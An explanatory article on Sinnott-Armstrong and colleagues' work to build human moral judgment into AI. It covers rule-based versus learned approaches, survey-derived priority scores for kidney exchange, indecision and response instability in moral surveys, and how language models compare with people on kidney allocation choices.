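# Walter Sinnott-Armstrong on building human moral judgment into AI

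## Sinnott-Armstrong, his co-authors and the choice between rules and learned judgments

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong is a moral philosopher at Duke University. Since 2015 he has worked with Jana Schaich Borg, a neuroscientist and data scientist, and Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist, on ways to build human moral judgment into artificial intelligence. They want machines to learn from many people's answers to moral questions and predict what people would judge right or wrong in a new case. They also want the machines to allow for what people themselves recognise as errors, such as judgments made out of ignorance or bias. Their main test case is deciding which of two patients should receive a kidney when there is only one. The three also wrote a book for general readers, *Moral AI: And How We Get There* (2024).

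Sinnott-Armstrong received his doctorate from Yale in 1982 and taught at Dartmouth College from 1981 to 2009. He then moved to Duke as Chauncey Stillman Distinguished Professor of Practical Ethics, with further appointments in law and in psychology and neuroscience. *Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, PhD*, a profile by the Coalition for Compassionate Care of California, lists 8 books, 21 edited collections and more than 250 articles and chapters. His 1988 book was about moral dilemmas in the strict sense of situations where a person ought to do each of two things but cannot do both. He later began to study moral judgment experimentally. In 2006 he, Schaich Borg and three others published a brain-imaging study of how consequences, action and intention affect people's verdicts. He and Schaich Borg direct Duke's Moral Attitudes and Decisions Lab, which uses methods ranging from surveys and brain scans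 to philosophical reflection, according to the Kenan Institute for Ethics in *MADLAB*.

Schaich Borg studies empathy and social cognition, and she brings skill in measuring how people judge. Conitzer, who has since moved from Duke to posts at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, works on game theory and computational social choice, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. For example, a husband who cannot give to his wife gives to a stranger, and the stranger's sister gives to the wife. A large pool has too many possible swaps for staff to compare by hand, so exchanges use algorithms to choose among them. Whoever writes such an algorithm has to decide which considerations should count when some patients must go without a kidney. In 2020, members of the group adapted one of these algorithms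 to reflect survey answers.

### Rules, data and a hybrid of the two

In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (2021), Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua August Skorburg, a philosopher at the University of Guelph, give the group's fullest answer to how a programmer should build morality into such a system. They start with the top-down approach, in which a programmer gives the machine a general moral principle and the machine applies it to cases.

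The best-known candidate comes from Isaac Asimov's fiction. His first law of robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Suppose one person attacks another, and the robot can protect the victim only by injuring the attacker. The law then forbids both acting and standing by. Asimov's second law, which requires robots to obey human orders, cannot be followed when one person orders the robot to go to the United States and another orders it to go to the United Kingdom.

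Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg also find problems with the better principles that philosophers have offered. Consequentialism holds that we should do whatever has the best consequences for everyone in the long run. A machine that took this as an instruction to minimise suffering and death might kill every human now, since nobody would suffer or die afterwards. A consequentialist who also counts the good in those lost lives can answer this objection. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg also object that the machine would need to know how each option affects all people far into the future, and this is harder to answer. A programmer who limits the calculation to some people and a short period needs to justify those limits.

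Simple rules such as "Don't kill" need much less information, but they have exceptions. Immanuel Kant seems to have held that lying is wrong even when only a lie will save a friend from a murderer, and most people would not want a machine to follow that rule. W. D. Ross avoided this problem with a list of seven basic duties, including fidelity, gratitude and justice, any of which can give way to another. In medical ethics, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress have four principles that work the same way: respect for autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. These lists come closer to how people think, but a machine would also need weights for duties that conflict, and the lists don't provide them. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg think the worst problem is that somebody has to pick the principles, and moral theorists disagree about them.

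The bottom-up approach avoids that choice by letting a machine learn patterns from many human judgments of cases, with no principle given in advance. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg sketch how it might go. Perhaps a thousand people each describe a hundred moral problems in their own words and mark which option is wrong. Each then judges a hundred problems that others wrote. A deep learning system trains on 90 percent of the scenarios and tries to predict the verdicts in the rest. The researchers revise it where it fails and test it again on fresh cases. (They call this "unsupervised" because nobody tells the system which categories matter. Most computer scientists would call training on people's verdicts supervised learning.)

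They raise two objections. The first is the amount of data required. A system with no information about which facts matter has to process every word, even the difference between "a" and "the", in case it helps to predict the verdict. The sketch above already requires 100,000 written problems. The second is opacity. The system may correctly predict that people will call an act wrong but give no reason that a person would recognise as one, and a patient deserves a reason when a kidney goes to someone else.

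The data objection has weakened somewhat since 2021. Large language models are already trained on enormous quantities of text, so a survey no longer has to teach the machine which words matter. Their opacity remains a serious problem.

Sinnott-Armstrong prefers a hybrid approach in which people name the morally relevant features and machine learning finds how people weigh them. A morally relevant feature is a fact about a person or act that people think should affect the decision, such as a patient's age or number of dependants. The method starts from these features and leaves open whether a Kantian, consequentialist or other theory explains them. It can also handle conflicts between features. If one patient would gain more years of life and the other has more children, the machine can use how people have traded years against children in other cases. The method needs only information about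 the listed features and a limited amount of data. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, described each patient by only four or five features and gave each participant 60 choices in a session. Because people supplied the features, the machine's output comes with reasons they can understand and dispute.

The hybrid still requires a choice, but of features instead of principles. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg make that choice by using surveys and experiments to find features that "are or are seen as morally relevant". People can see a feature as morally relevant when it is not, so a survey in a prejudiced town could produce a prejudiced list. To correct for this, the two aim at idealized judgment, the judgment a person would make without ignorance, confusion or bias. This remedy depends heavily on whether anyone can work out what that judgment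 would be. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg also concede that their method may be more accurately called a supervised form of the bottom-up approach than a hybrid.

### The trust game and the runaway train

Before the group came to favour learning from surveys, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017), in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, gave equal space to reworking game theory so that it could represent moral reasons. They wrote the paper for the "blue sky" track of AAAI, a major AI conference, and it reports no experiment. They complained that AI had advanced through general methods that work across applications, such as maximising expected utility, but had only ad hoc rules for moral decisions in each setting.

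Their main example is the trust game, a standard experiment in economics. Player 1 holds $100 and may pass any part of it to player 2. The experimenter triples whatever she passes, and player 2 may return any part of what he receives. If she passes $50, he receives $150. If he then returns $75, she ends with $125, the $50 she kept plus the $75 he returned, and he ends with $75.

Standard game theory, assuming that each player wants only money, predicts that none of this will happen. The analysis works backwards from the last move. Player 2 has $150, and because the game ends after his move, he has nothing to gain by returning any of it, so he keeps it all. Player 1 expects this. She would have $50 left if she passed $50 and $100 if she passed nothing, so she passes nothing. They finish with $100 and $0, each at least $25 worse off than in the friendlier version.

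Real people generally do give money in both roles. Conitzer and colleagues think this is probably because many people consider it wrong for player 2 to keep everything after player 1 has trusted him, and player 1 expects him to think so. They doubt that the players cannot follow the reasoning, which is quite simple.

Conitzer and colleagues accept that players' utilities can capture altruism by including some concern for each other, but they say this misses betrayal. Whether player 2 betrays player 1 by keeping the $150 depends on what player 1 gave up by trusting him, which in turn depends on how the game would have gone otherwise. Finding that out requires solving the game, so one has to work out the players' preferences while solving it rather than beforehand.

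Conitzer had already worked on a way to do this with Joshua Letchford and Kamal Jain in 2008. Their method solves the game, changes the players' preferences based on the solution, and solves it again. After the change, player 2 wants player 1 to receive at least what she could have had in the previous solution, unless that would leave him worse off than he would have been in it. In the trust game, the previous solution gave her $100 and him nothing. So if she passes $50, he now wants to return at least $50, which brings her back to $100. He still keeps up to $100, which is better than nothing, so the exception does not apply. The rule sets a minimum and does not require fairness, so the $75 in the example is more than he has to return after this first change of preferences.

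In slides of the same title, Sinnott-Armstrong, Schaich Borg and colleagues illustrate the change in behaviour with a smaller example, a "parking game". If player 1 waits, she gets 3 and player 2 gets 0. If she moves aside, player 2 can steal the spot, which gives her 0 and him 3, or drive past, which gives her 4 and him 1. A selfish player 2 would steal the spot, so player 1 waits. Under the revised preferences, player 2 wants her to get at least 3, so he drives past. She can then safely move aside, and both get more than if she had waited.

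The result is neat but narrow, because the 2008 method covers only games with two players who can both see everything that has happened, as in chess but not poker. A deeper limit comes from the game tree, the branching diagram of moves and payoffs that game theorists use. In one example, a runaway train will kill one person on the track unless player 1 diverts it to another track, where it will kill one other person. The tree has two mirror-image branches, each with one death. The labels "do nothing" and "divert the train" are there for the reader and aren't part of the mathematics. Yet many people, philosophers included, think it wrong to divert the train, because that is killing someone, while leaving it alone is only letting someone die. No method that looks only at the tree can tell these apart. Conitzer and colleagues therefore propose marking one action at every decision point as "passive",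 so that moral rules can use the distinction.

It is unclear how many such marks a tree would need. The slides add the case of a doctor who can save either their own patient or someone else's, and the payoffs again do not show the relationship that distinguishes the two choices. What people deserve raises a similar problem. The method might take account of blame that a player earned earlier in the same game, but a criminal conviction from years before would have to be added from outside the game. Each of these fixes requires a little of the case-by-case rule-writing that the authors hoped to avoid.

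### Learning from labelled cases

The paper's other route is machine learning, in a form that anticipates the later hybrid. Researchers describe each dilemma by a list of features, people say which action is wrong, and the machine learns to predict their verdicts from the features. For a self-driving car about to crash, the features might include the expected number of deaths and who was at fault. For deciding who gets a kidney, they might include the chance of rejection and how urgently each patient needs it. Even within kidney allocation, people can dispute which features belong on the list, such as whether a patient has given a large sum to medical research. For a system that works across many fields, Conitzer and colleagues look to psychologists' lists of broad moral concerns, such as harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

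The output can be a plain "right" or "wrong", a degree of wrongness, or a probability that the act is wrong. The two approaches can also be combined by using a verdict from the game-theoretic method as one more feature for the machine to weigh. Sinnott-Armstrong and his co-authors gave two reasons for using features. In 2017 they judged that language technology was too weak for a machine to work from a dilemma described in ordinary words, but that is no longer true. Their other reason, that a moral agent should be able to explain its choices, does not depend on the state of the technology.

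People will often disagree about the cases. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that the system could follow one person's or one group's values, let models of many people vote, or use only the values that everyone shares. They also noticed that the wording of a dilemma, or its place in a series, can change people's answers, a problem that recurs in all the later work. A machine should reproduce those shifts if it is built to predict what people say, but avoid them if it is built to judge coherently. The 2017 paper does not choose between these aims.

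In 2014, Swarat Chaudhuri and Moshe Vardi raised the broader worry that a machine that learns morality from people can at best match them. Conitzer and colleagues reply that combining many people's views may cancel out each person's particular mistakes, so that the system judges better than any individual. A learning algorithm may even overrule some of the judgments it learned from. They add that machine learning may uncover unnoticed general principles behind our judgments, which people could use to improve their own moral thinking.

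The first reply works for mistakes that differ from person to person, but not for mistakes that most people share, so a common prejudice will survive a vote. The second needs a way to tell a moral principle from a systematic error, because a machine could find either in the data. Neither reply is enough without a separate way to correct the judgments the machine is given. Sinnott-Armstrong and his co-authors were modest about the near term and said that even human-level moral decisions by a machine would be a great accomplishment.

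### Who paid for the work

The first money came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The institute's grant, "How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence", ran from 2015 to 2018, according to Duke University's profile, *Walter Sinnott-Armstrong*, and the 2017 paper acknowledges it. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's *How to Use Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Human Moral Intelligence* records a further $205,147 for July 2018 to August 2020, for a project that Schaich Borg directed. According to the project's description, moral algorithms cannot replace human judgment and "humans must remain in the loop".

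OpenAI's funding came next and attracted far more attention. eWeek reported that the grant was worth $1 million and quoted Duke's aim of developing algorithms that predict human moral judgments in medicine, law and business when morally relevant features conflict. Duke's entry for the grant, *Making Moral AI*, gives its dates as 1 July 2022 to 30 June 2026, while press reports in November 2024 said it would end in 2025. Duke's record is the better authority, and a one-year extension of a three-year award would explain the difference. Heise, in *Predicting moral decisions*, describes the money as funding a professorship, but Duke lists a research grant with Sinnott-Armstrong as principal investigator.

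Heise also reports that Sinnott-Armstrong told the news site TechCrunch he was not allowed to talk about the work. The record is more open than that suggests. Boerstler and colleagues had already thanked OpenAI for its support in a paper of August 2024. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) did the same in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, as did Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) in *Moral Change or Noise?*. None of the three papers names the award, so it is uncertain how much of their support came from "Making Moral AI", though the dates and subject fit. All three report difficulties for the method, which is some reassurance that the sponsor did not choose the findings. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Sinnott-Armstrong also discloses that he founded and owns a company called Patient Preference Predictors and sits on an AI advisory panel for Grow Therapy.

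## Turning survey answers into kidney priorities

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and other members of the group tried out the hybrid approach on a kidney exchange algorithm. They began by recruiting 100 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each person named four features that a policy for allocating kidneys "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not to.

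Age came first, with 80 people for and 10 against, although the survey had mentioned age as an example, which probably raised its count. Aspects of health that people see as within a patient's control, such as diet and drug use, came second (53 for, 5 against), and other health problems unrelated to the kidneys came third (44 for, 9 against). Only 18 people supported the next factor, dependants, so Freedman and colleagues kept the top three. Answers to an open question partly depend on what comes to mind. Only nine people proposed criminal record, but the researchers concede that 30 might have said yes if asked about it directly.

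For the second survey, they gave each feature two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. These values make eight profiles and 28 possible pairs. A new group of 289 people chose which patient in each pair should get the only kidney, making 8,092 choices in total.

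### From choices to scores

The Bradley-Terry model turns pairwise choices into one score per profile. It treats each comparison as a contest, in which a profile's chance of winning is its share of the two scores added together:

P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

Only the ratios between scores matter, so Freedman and colleagues set the top score at 1 and used a statistical program to find the other scores that best fit the choices.

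| Age | Drinking | Skin cancer in remission | Comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | rare | no | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30 | rare | yes | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30 | frequent | no | 63.2% | 0.103 |
| 70 | rare | no | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30 | frequent | yes | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70 | rare | yes | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70 | frequent | no | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70 | frequent | yes | 6.4% | 0.003 |

The model therefore predicts that the top profile beats the second in 1 / (1 + 0.236), or about 81%, of their contests. People penalized heavy drinking more than a history of cancer, but no single feature determined the ranking. A healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank ranked above a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had a history of cancer.

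Because each profile has a single score, the model's predictions must be consistent with one another. The odds are about 4.2 to 1 that the first profile beats the second and 2.3 to 1 that the second beats the third, so the predicted odds that the first beats the third must be the product, 9.7 to 1. People's actual choices may not follow this rule, and a fitted model's predictions usually differ slightly from the observed shares.

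The top score is more than four times the second because people seldom chose against the top patient. This doesn't mean they thought saving that patient was four times as important. If everyone slightly preferred one patient to another, the gap in scores would be enormous even though nobody thought the difference mattered much.

### What happens when scores break ties

A kidney exchange has to find a set of swaps that can go ahead together. Freedman and colleagues run the matching algorithm twice. The first run ignores age, drinking and cancer and finds the largest number of patients who can receive a kidney. Among the solutions that match that many patients, the second run picks the one whose patients have the highest total score.

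Suppose one patient has type A blood and a type B donor, while two other patients have type B blood and type A donors. The first patient can swap with either of the others but not with both. Either swap gives two transplants, so the scores determine which type B patient is left out. The algorithm would choose a solution that gave three transplants regardless of the scores. The researchers used the scores only to break ties because they had never asked anyone to weigh, say, two patients of one profile against three of another.

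They then compared this algorithm with the standard one, which breaks ties arbitrarily, in 20 simulated runs of five years each. Pairs joined and left the pool every day, and half of the proposed matches fell through, to imitate late medical and logistical problems. Both algorithms matched about 62% of pairs overall. The standard one matched all profiles at about the same rate, while the new one matched the top profile nearly twice as often as the bottom one.

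Almost all of the difference was among pairs with hard-to-match blood types, in which the patient has type O, the donor has type AB, or both. Type O patients can accept only type O kidneys, and only type AB patients can accept type AB kidneys. Other pairs usually find a match even if they lose a tie. But tiebreaking greatly lowers the chance of a transplant for a 70-year-old heavy drinker with type O blood.

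The order of the scores mattered much more than their size. Freedman and colleagues replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones running from 1 down to 0.993, and the results barely changed. The two sets can still lead to different choices. One patient from the top profile and one from the bottom beat two from the second profile under the original scores (1.003 to 0.472 in total), but lose under the evenly spaced ones (1.993 to 1.998). Such cases must have been rare in the simulated pools, given how similar the results were. The Bradley-Terry model therefore matters less to the outcome than it may seem. When everyone judges every pair, ranking the profiles by the number of comparisons they won gives the same order.

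### Why no exchange has taken up the scores

Freedman and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and do not recommend using its scores on real patients. A real exchange would need to distinguish more than two ages. People making the judgments should be able to ask an expert what skin cancer in remission means for a patient's future. Online survey-takers also may not represent the public. The researchers would include patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff, though they doubt that medical training helps anyone decide how much a patient's small children should count.

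No working exchange appears to have adopted such weights. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) makes the rules for the US national exchange. The points table in OPTN's *Revising Priority Points in Kidney Paired Donation Program* (2019) gives every match 100 points to start. It adds 100 if the patient is under 18, 150 if the patient once donated an organ, and 0.07 for each day of waiting. Patients who are hard to match get much more. The table adds 2,000 points for a patient whose antibodies would react to almost every donor, and 500 for one whose own donor has type AB blood. It doesn't include drinking or cancer history. The US exchange chooses the set of swaps with the most points, so the points can do more than break ties, and one very hard-to-match patient can outweigh several easier transplants.

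The British scheme is closer in structure to the 2020 experiment. Under the rules in *Living Donor Kidney Transplantation* (2026), from the UK's blood and transplant service (NHSBT), the number and type of exchanges come first, and points are used only to choose among the solutions that remain. Patients get 50 points for each earlier matching run they took part in, and fewer for antibodies, a good tissue match and donors of similar age. They get no points for their own age, drinking or cancer history.

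Both exchanges use points mainly to help people who have waited or are hard to match. Weights from the 2020 survey would instead prioritize many of those people by age and habits, which would be a considerable change of purpose.

### How people say they decide

Freedman and colleagues had only eight profiles, so they could give each one its own score without a theory of how people combine age, drinking and cancer. This doesn't work with realistic detail, because six features with ten values each make a million profiles. Researchers then need a formula, usually a linear one that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results.

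The 20 interviews behind *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* suggest that many people do something else. Between January and July 2024, the researchers asked US adults to imagine being on a hospital committee writing rules for kidney allocation. Participants said which patient features should count, then discussed three pairs of patients. The descriptions covered expected years of life gained, dependants, obesity, working hours, time on the waiting list and serious past crimes. The researchers designed two of the pairs to be hard, and participants split 14 to 6 on one and 12 to 8 on the other.

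Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules. Some cared whether a patient had any dependants but not how many. One compared leaving one child without a parent to leaving two, and said that "the suffering is enormous in both situations". A linear score can't represent this view, because if the first child adds ten points, the second must add ten more. Others counted waiting time only from about five years, having heard that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. A few counted dependants only if the patient was young, because the children would then probably be young too.

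Participants also differed in how they reached a decision. Some tallied points for each patient. Others set features aside until one remained, but for the same hard pair of patients, one person decided by years of life gained and another by time on the waiting list. Many said that assigning weights came closest to their own method, but they could say only which features counted more, not how much more.

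Six people expressed uncertainty, and some said more information might change their answer. Four changed their minds during the interview. One had said that working hours should not matter, then started to treat them as a sign of how well a patient would live after the operation. The group used repeated surveys to study the separate problem of how much people's answers shift between sessions.

Thirteen participants thought AI could be useful here, and 17 wanted cautious use with substantial human oversight. One liked the idea of letting a computer do "the cold math" so nobody had to feel guilty about the result. Another worried that machines "don't think like a human" and might rank patients by priorities the participant did not share.

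Twenty interviews can show that people use these rules but not how common each rule is. People's stated reasons may also differ from their actual ones. A linear formula might misdescribe someone's reasoning but still predict most of their answers.

The group's next model, presented in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025), is designed to reproduce both people's answers and their reasoning. It splits each decision into two steps. First, it learns from a person's choices how that person simplifies each feature. The person might ignore working hours, reduce dependants to "none" or "some", or count each extra year of life for less than the one before. The rule for one feature can depend on the value of another. The model then combines the simplified features by a fixed method, such as counting how many favour each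 patient or applying the Bradley-Terry formula. On kidney decisions, it matched or beat the accuracy of earlier models. The clearer gain is in explanation, because someone could look at the learned rule for dependants and say whether it matches their own.

### When people would rather flip a coin

The 289 people in the 2020 study had to choose a patient every time. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of letting people flip a coin instead. They asked two groups to make 15 choices between kidney patients. The 60 people who had to choose gave 751 votes to the more popular patient in each pair and 149 to the other, a split of 83% to 17%. The 62 people who could also flip a coin gave 581 votes to the more popular patient, 74 to the other and 275 to the coin.

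Researchers commonly assume that people who won't choose see the two patients as equal, so they count each coin flip as half a vote for each patient. This gives the more popular patient 77% of the vote, while discarding the coin flips gives 89%. Neither figure matches the 83% from the group that had to choose, and statistical tests rejected both methods of counting. If the groups were otherwise alike, about 70% of the coin flips would have become votes for the more popular patient under a forced choice. Many people who chose the coin flip apparently preferred one patient but did not want to act on that preference.

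Philosophers usually discuss coin flips in cases where the options are equal, as when a guard in *Sophie's Choice* forces a mother to choose which of her children will die. McElfresh and colleagues found that people also want to flip a coin when patients differ. In one example, two patients are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker when they had to choose, but most preferred a coin flip when it was an option. A forced-choice survey would therefore produce a strong priority for the lighter drinker based on a difference of one drink a week.

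McElfresh and colleagues ran a larger survey to learn why people flipped coins. For each person, they fitted several mathematical rules to 20 answers and tested them on another 20. Among the 106 people who flipped at least once, the conventional rule, "flip when the patients are nearly equal", predicted best for only 29. For 22 people, the best rule was to flip when both patients had strong claims. A small neural network predicted best for 30 people, but it didn't reveal why they flipped. Twenty answers per person is a small sample, so some people were probably matched to the wrong rule, but no single rule came close to fitting everyone.

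This matters for the tie-breaking algorithm because its scores come from people who weren't given the option of a coin flip. When two patients' scores are close, many people might prefer a lottery to a ranking. The standard algorithm does not quite provide a lottery, since its arbitrary choices depend on details of the software. An exchange could use scores when the differences are large and a real lottery when they are small, but a survey would have to offer a coin flip to find out how large a difference people think should justify a ranking.

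### Language models and the same patients

A general-purpose language model will answer moral questions without special training. Published comparisons with human judgments give reasons to doubt that it could replace these surveys, though they cover older models.

Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a test of text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, both already outdated when the university announced the result in January 2026. The researchers compared the two models' predictions of how people would rate 60 situations with average ratings from 940 people. The predictions correlated with the human averages but were clearly off in 52 of the 60 cases. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts too high and bad acts too low. One model used only nine different scores and the other 16, while the human averages took 57 values. Part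 of this difference arises because an average over many people can take almost any value, while a single rating tends to be a round number.

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, first released in June 2025, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave the eight profiles from the 2020 study to language models of that period, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro. (John Dickerson also co-wrote both earlier kidney studies.) Every model agreed with people on the two highest-ranked and the two lowest-ranked profiles. The models differed from people on the middle four, where features conflict. People tended slightly to put age before drinking, and many of the models did the opposite. Some models never traded one feature off against the other. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. On a separate set of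 questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured patients with fewer dependants, unlike most people.

The models were also much more uniform than people. On that second set, 17% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of a model's answers when Dickerson and colleagues asked it the same questions repeatedly. A hospital would not want a system whose answers vary at random, but uniformity is a fault if somebody uses the model in place of a survey, because the minority view disappears. The models also rarely chose the coin flip, and rewording that option as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference for most of them.

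Dickerson and colleagues gave four smaller open models further training on 3,960 human choices from the coin-flip research. The accuracy of the best model, Qwen-3-14B, rose from 58% to 77% on new forced choices, and from 45% to 66% when a coin flip was possible. A simple decision tree trained on the same answers reached 78% and 64%, so the language model's broad knowledge added little here. The trained models did start to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips came where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed over three-quarters of the cases where the person had wanted to flip.

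## Correcting judgments for ignorance, confusion and bias

A kidney transplant surgeon told Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg about waking at 3 a.m. to the news that a car crash had killed a donor. He had a few minutes to choose which of his patients would get the kidney, because the chance of a successful transplant was falling. He was groggy, he could not read the patients' charts, and he presumably liked some of them more than others.

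Hospitals have ethics committees partly to avoid decisions like this. But committees often meet too briefly to review all the facts, and members may listen to some colleagues more than others or have different values from the public that pays for the hospital. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg therefore want a program that predicts what the surgeon, or the public, would say in better conditions. Their method, "artificial improved democracy" (AID), starts from surveys of the public, as a democracy might, and then corrects the answers for common errors.

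Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg take the idea of correcting public opinion from Thurgood Marshall, a justice of the US Supreme Court. Marshall argued in the 1970s that Americans knew too little about the death penalty to judge it, and that better-informed people would find it "shocking, unjust, and unacceptable". Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say a 1976 study by Austin Sarat and Neil Vidmar confirmed this. They conclude more generally that researchers can use statistics to estimate what people would believe if they knew more. Governments and hospitals could then base policy on the estimate, though the two authors expect this to be controversial.

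The philosophical background is the ideal observer theory Roderick Firth set out in 1951. On this theory, very roughly, we are justified in believing that an act is wrong if and only if an ideal observer would disapprove of it and of other acts of the same kind. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg require this observer to be informed, rational and impartial, which rules out ignorance, confusion and bias. They use morally relevant features to decide which acts are "of the same kind". An observer who condemned killing a bald person but approved of killing a similar person with hair would be incoherent, though it makes sense to judge a killing in self-defence differently from one out of hatred.

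Some ideal observer theorists hold that the observer's disapproval makes an act wrong. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg claim only that it is evidence of wrongness, so they can accept that an ideal observer might sometimes be mistaken. They also deny imposing outside standards on anyone, because people already criticise each other's moral judgments as ignorant or biased, even if they forget to apply the same test to their own.

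Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) had already proposed an AI version of the ideal observer in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*. Their adviser would be dispassionate and consistent but would take account of its user's own principles. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's version would learn people's values from their choices in surveys.

### How the corrections would work

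To correct for ignorance, researchers could give groups different amounts of information, from none to a lot, and measure how their choices differ. Suppose people give low priority to patients with skin cancer in remission, but stop doing so once they learn how long such patients usually live. If they agree that the new fact is relevant, they should also agree that their informed judgment is better, or at least closer to their real values. The program would then predict the informed choice. Someone still has to choose which facts to present, and two accurate leaflets, one about survival rates and one about the patients' children, could push people in opposite directions.

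To look for confusion, researchers could show people pairs of patients who differ in three, six or nine features. If someone gives a feature great weight only when the patients differ in nine, the long description may have overwhelmed them. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg concede that this is hard to tell apart from a reasonable response to context. In their example, having five children might count for less if the patient has a conviction for child abuse, so a person who discounts the children only when the longer description mentions the conviction isn't confused.

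Bias is easiest to correct where people agree on what should not count. In the group's surveys, nearly everyone wanted the choice of patient to ignore race, religion, gender, sexual orientation, politics, wealth and dependence on government aid. Researchers can leave such facts out of the descriptions of patients. In *AI Methods in Bioethics*, Skorburg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer (2020) would also remove race or religion from the model if it influenced people's choices after they had said it should not, so that the model follows their stated views.

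Leaving race out of a model does not remove its influence if the model still uses something that correlates with it, such as a post code. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest comparing a black patient's chance of getting a kidney with a white patient's, "other features being equal", and correcting any gap. The test requires data on each patient's race, even though the scoring model does not.

Taken literally, the test would find no bias, because a model that never sees race gives the same score to any two patients whose other features, including their post codes, are identical. To catch the indirect bias, the test has to hold fixed only the features that people accept as relevant and let the post codes vary. Even then, it doesn't show what to do about an accepted feature that correlates with race or disability. For example, the group's surveys have included the hours a patient could work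 after the transplant, which probably puts many disabled patients at a disadvantage. Whether that is a bias or a legitimate consideration is a moral question.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe these experiments as rough suggestions and say they had not tested all of them. They also leave the decision with the surgeon. He would train the program in advance by judging hundreds of conflicts between patients. At 3 a.m. he would make his own choice and then see what the program predicts he would say without ignorance, confusion or bias. If the prediction matched his choice, he could be more confident in it; otherwise he would have a reason to think again, or to ask the ethics committee if there was time.

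This should work better against the effects of a bad night than against mistakes the surgeon makes consistently. A program that learned from his judgments will reproduce any prejudice that affects all of them, unless one of the corrections removes it.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would extend the method to informed consent, the requirement that patients understand a treatment or study before agreeing to it. They cite the bioethicist Lynn Jansen's work on cancer patients who join early-phase drug trials. These trials rarely help participants, but patients who join often expect a large benefit, so their consent may not be truly informed. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg ask whether these patients would still join if they understood the odds. Some might want to take part however small the chance of benefit, while others would change their minds. The two authors leave the question open but think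 AI methods might help to answer it. Unlike the kidney program, which predicts a judgment about other people, this one would predict a patient's choice about their own body. A doctor could also explain the odds again and ask whether the patient still wants to join.

### Asking the same question again

All of these corrections assume that a person has a fairly steady judgment underneath the errors. The group tested this by asking people the same questions repeatedly. In the larger of two studies by Boerstler and colleagues, 52 people judged pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, individuals almost never changed their answer. On three contested pairs, they went against their usual choice 12% to 14% of the time.

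The number of differences between the patients did not explain this instability. All three contested pairs differed in five features, but so did one of the easy pairs, and people's answers to that pair were 99% stable. People wavered most when their other answers implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims. So showing people fewer features, as in the test for confusion, may do little to steady their answers if the remaining features still conflict.

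In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale. The analysis covers only the 404 of 1,410 participants who completed at least three valid sessions. They were probably more diligent than those who dropped out, so the results may understate how much people in general waver. Participants could complete up to five sessions, about two days apart on average, each with 60 comparisons of patients described by eight features. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered each time so that people would not recognise them.

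Someone who attended all five sessions therefore saw each repeated pair ten times. Suppose she chose patient A eight times and patient B twice. The researchers divide the count of her more common choice by the number of showings, so her response stability is 0.8 and her response instability is 0.2. The lowest possible stability is 0.5, but a person who flipped a coin every time would average about 0.62 over ten showings, because one side usually comes up more often by luck.

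An instability of 0.2 matters a good deal for a survey that includes each question only once. There are 45 ways to pick two of her ten answers, and the two answers differ in 16 of them. Two surveys on different days would therefore have about a 36% chance of recording opposite judgments from her.

Average instability in the study ranged from about 6% to 20%, depending on the pair. It was lowest when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other, and higher when the features were evenly split. In one evenly split pair, the first patient had waited seven years and was of normal weight, while the second had waited three years and was underweight. But the second patient had two dependants, while the first had none, and was less likely to reject the kidney.

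Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions for 10,000 random pairs of patients. Agreement fell slightly as the gap between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12). The researchers divided people at the median on both measures, so "unstable" here means less stable than the median participant.

| Repeated answers | Fitted models | People | What happened over the sessions |
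|---|---|---|---|
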